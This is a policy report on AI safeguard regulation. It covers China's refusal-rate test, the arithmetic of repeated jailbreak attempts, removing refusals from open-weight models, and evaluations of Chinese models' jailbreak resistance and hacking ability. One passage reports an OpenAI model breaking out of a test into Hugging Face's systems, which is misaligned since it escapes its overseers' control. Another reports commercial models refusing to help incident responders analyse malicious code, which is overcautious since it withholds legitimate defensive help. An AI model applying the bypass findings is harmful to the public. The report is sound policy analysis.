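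China may introduce more tests. In July 2026 the authorities began building a benchmark to evaluate the safety of AI models, with data leaks and false answers among the concerns, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. It would have more legal force than the recommended standard that contains the refusal test.

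### What a 5% failure rate means for a persistent user

A 95% refusal rate describes the response to a single question, but a user can try many times. If each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. The same calculation shows how much a higher refusal rate would reduce these chances.

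| Refusal rate | Attempts for a better than even chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 45 |
| 97% | 23 | 76 |
| 99% | 69 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,302 |

If the refusal rate rises from 95% to NetEase's 97%, a persistent user needs nine more questions for an even chance of getting an answer, which might take a few minutes. The number of attempts becomes a nuisance only at 99% and above, and even then a program could make a few thousand attempts without much trouble if nobody was watching the account.

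Chinese rules therefore also limit the number of attempts. TC260-003 told providers to take measures such as suspension against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. If attempts are independent, a user would have a 14% chance of getting an answer within three attempts and 23% within five. The limit reduces the chance of getting an answer much more than raising the refusal rate by two percentage points would. The 2025 standard keeps the rule but lets each provider choose the number. However, the limit works only on questions that the provider's software recognises as forbidden, and the model is probably best at refusing those.

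Real attempts are not independent, so the risk can be much lower than the table suggests. A 5% failure rate across a question bank could mean that the model always answers 5% of the questions and always refuses the rest. If 100 people each kept asking one fixed question, about five would then succeed on the first try and the others never would. With independent attempts, about 90 would succeed within 45 tries.

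The risk can also be much higher, because a person learns from each refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after every failure. The chance of at least one success would then pass 50% on the eighth attempt and 90% on the seventeenth, compared with the fourteenth and forty-fifth if the chance stayed at 5%. People also share what works, so a jailbreak that took the first person 200 attempts may take the second person only one.

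Chinese services make this kind of learning harder in one respect. Bit Wise notes that they usually close a chat after a refusal, so the user has to start again. The standard's pass mark measures the share of listed questions that a model refuses when each is asked once, so it does not count any of this.

### Is a fixed pass mark a good rule?

The best argument for the Chinese test is that providers and officials can both tell whether a model has passed. When the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Claude Fable 5, they had no agreed test to run. In Europe, it may take years of argument to settle what "sufficiently robust" safeguards means. An official with the question bank and an account could check a 95% refusal rate in a few days. A quick test also suits a regulator that is accepting more than two filings a day.

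The limit on refusing permitted questions is the part most worth copying. A model that declines everything fails the test. GovAI's proposal that developers publish how many harmless questions they block would also keep such a model from scoring well, but it wouldn't automatically fail it. However, the Chinese limit covers only the subjects in its question bank, which are mostly Chinese politics, culture and history. A chatbot that refused to answer any pharmacology student or network engineer could still pass, even though the standard's main text says it should answer them.

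The test is weak mainly because developers write and ask the questions themselves, so they can choose ones that their models already handle well. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it, which comes close to recommending that they train to the test. Monthly updates and the regulator's own unpublished tests reduce the problem, but the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected those tests to focus on political content too.

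The test also includes no attacker who adapts to the model's answers. Bit Wise points out that it uses simple questions and answers and requires no red-teaming, so a model could pass and still comply when a user rephrased a request. A separate Chinese standard covers attacks on machine-learning systems, and the 2025 standard requires providers to monitor user inputs for malicious content, but neither affects whether a model meets the 95% minimum. To measure how well a model resists a determined user, a regulator would have to add skilled testers and record how long they took to succeed, as the UK's AI Security Institute does.

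Finally, the score does not measure harm, so an offensive joke and a working method for making a pathogen would each count as one wrong answer out of 300. A regulator would do better to set the required rate for weapons questions by uplift, since 95% may be more than enough for textbook information but is far too low for help that an attacker could get nowhere else. The rate also covers only services offered to the public in China, so it does not apply to anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it privately.

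A government that sets a minimum refusal rate must also decide which questions models should refuse, and China uses that power mainly for censorship. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and that some officials worry that too much control will hold back the country's industry. A legislature that wanted a rate for weapons questions alone could write a short list of subjects into the law, leave out catch-all categories like China's "other content prohibited by laws", and require a public vote to extend the list.

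## Open-weight models, whose refusals can be removed

Most rules on safeguards are written for developers that still control their models after release and can patch a jailbreak, close an account or withdraw the product. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all three. Anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away, run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and keep a copy whatever the developer does later. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

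A regulator should assume that a determined attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the risk depends almost entirely on what the model can do. With a closed model, the risk also depends on how well the safeguards hold. Refusals in open-weight models still matter for ordinary users, who rarely alter the models and often use them through a hosting company that can add its own classifiers.

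Mistakes also last longer with open-weight models. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a month want a model's help with a weapon. If a jailbreak works on a closed model for two weeks before the developer fixes it, about 50 of them get help. If an open-weight model can help them and stays useful for two years, 2,400 people get help.

### What evaluators found in Chinese models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The government had an interest in the outcome,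 since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But presentation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The results show how thoroughly each developer had trained its models to refuse, but not how the models would behave after someone altered them.

CAISI's tests of a newer model, GLM-5.2, had more mixed results. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used public jailbreaks, and that the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American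 ones. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting. It left the model's refusal training in place, but anyone with the weights can remove it.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple attacks got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive cyber tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks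 in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. This finding matters more than the bypass rates because, if removing refusals had badly damaged the model, an attacker would have had to choose between a capable model and a compliant one.

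### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between the release of a new open model and that of the closed model that performs about as well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it put the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though the second figure rests on fewer tests.

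Estimates for general ability are less consistent. CAISI judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models, and that the gap with China was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The gap could be narrowing in hacking but not elsewhere, so a regulator should not apply one figure to every danger. AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

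AISI also cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large advance in hacking that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. At first, open models did not match it. When the British and American testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

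A month later GLM-5.3 came much closer. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and an open model with similar results on that test followed about four months later. The US government also estimated a gap of about four months for GLM-5.3. Irregular found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

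Open models are also cheap, which lets attackers make more attempts. AISI calculated that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

There is less evidence of real harm. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use these models, but it doesn't show whether this attacker would have failed without one.

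### What a developer can test before publishing

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can train private copies to be as dangerous as it can make them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. One copy practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another practised hacking challenges.

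Both copies did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even this training had not brought the larger version of gpt-oss up to High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the larger version's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models.

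This is a much better test than measuring how often the published model refuses, because it covers the case where the refusals are gone. Attackers are also unlikely to have had better training methods than OpenAI at the time. But how reassuring the result is depends on where the High threshold is set, and o3 fell below that threshold despite outscoring most virologists in tests. The comparison with rival models has the usual weakness that the baseline moves as rivals release new models. The result will also become outdated, because people can apply training methods invented in 2027 to weights published in 2025.

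Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge through further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of it on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

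The result addresses one objection to filtering, that a little retraining would undo it, but two others remain. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool, so filtering does less against an attacker who can find the right documents. The models were also tiny compared with those of the leading developers, and the general problems with filtering, such as the loss of useful biology knowledge, might be worse at full scale.

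Developers can also delay publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told the reporters Baptista and Chen that such protections are harder to enforce once other people can alter the model. Anthropic's results a month later support the critics, although the delay also gave defenders some warning.

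### How the rules treat published weights

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. Developers of the most capable open models therefore have the same duties as developers of closed ones. The Code of Practice calls for safeguards that withstand further training meant to remove them, but no developer can promise this for refusals in a published model. In practice, a signatory publishing a model would have to show that it is not dangerous enough to need such safeguards.

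The AI Office's power to restrict or recall a model is also much weaker for open-weight models, because the Office can stop the developer from distributing the weights but cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Most people who remove refusals would not become responsible as developers under the Act either. The Commission's guidelines suggest, as a rough test, that this happens only if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

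California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no exemption for open weights, and SB 53 treats making a model available for others to modify as deployment. But their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a limit meant to protect small companies. This would exempt Z.ai, which develops one of the strongest open models, from those duties. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI, so another doubling in 2026 would still leave it below half the threshold. The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing models before release reportedly covers only closed ones.

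China has begun to consider rules on publishing model weights, which its refusal test does not cover. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the national standards body is drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. If the final controls keep those terms, Chinese developers will probably be able to keep publishing weights.

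### Do open models make duties on closed ones pointless?

The security researcher Niels Provos and Saif Khan, who used to work on export-control policy, have argued that restricting American models without a plan for comparable open ones does not slow the spread of dangerous abilities and leaves American defenders with weaker tools, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* reports a similar view from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He said that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

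In Hall's own example, strict refusals hindered the victim of an attack. In summer 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help with the investigation, but commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

The argument is strongest for abilities that open models already have, for the reason Anthropic gave in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, and much weaker for abilities that only closed models have. Fasano and colleagues say that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became public. Those flaws still had to be repaired, but nobody could have had that head start if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

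Access controls on closed models may also affect how long open models lag behind them. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, checking who holds an account helps stop individual misuse and also slows the development of open models.

How much time is enough depends on what people use it for. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Four months may be enough to repair widely used software if its owners are ready, but far too little to build new vaccine capacity. For each danger, a regulator could ask whether defenders can finish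 their work within the gap.

Advocates of duties on publication would put the strictest requirement just before publication, the last point at which the developer can change its mind. A law could require a test like OpenAI's, with refusals removed and outside reviewers checking the result, before a developer publishes a model above a certain level of ability. It could also require a period of limited access first, so that defenders could prepare.

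The main difficulty is jurisdiction. The United States cannot easily stop a Beijing company from publishing a model's weights, and a duty that bound only American developers would push users towards Chinese models. China's interest in rules for publication and Z.ai's voluntary delay suggest that an agreement on minimum testing might be possible, but neither is a commitment.

Such a duty would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that organisations can run open models privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them without fearing that a company will change or withdraw them. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it hard to get special access to closed models. Countries without leading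 laboratories also build on open weights, as Singapore did for its flagship model. Stoica objects to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems. These are good reasons to reserve the strictest duties for the few models that show dangerous abilities in tests.

### Controls outside the model

If regulators cannot rely on a model to refuse, they can make the next step of an attack harder. The clearest opportunity is in biology, because an attacker needs materials as well as information. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to assemble.

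Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed chatbot, an altered open model or a textbook. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace it. A rule tied to research funding does not cover privately funded buyers, who can look for a supplier that does not screen. Laboratories with their own synthesis machines may not need a supplier. DNA screening also does not cover chemicals or explosives, which need their own controls.

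Hacking has no comparable point at which an attacker must order something, so defenders have to make the targets harder to break into. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an AI agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. These controls protect organisations from their own agents, but an attacker can ignore them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. AISI gives the same advice for the months before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.
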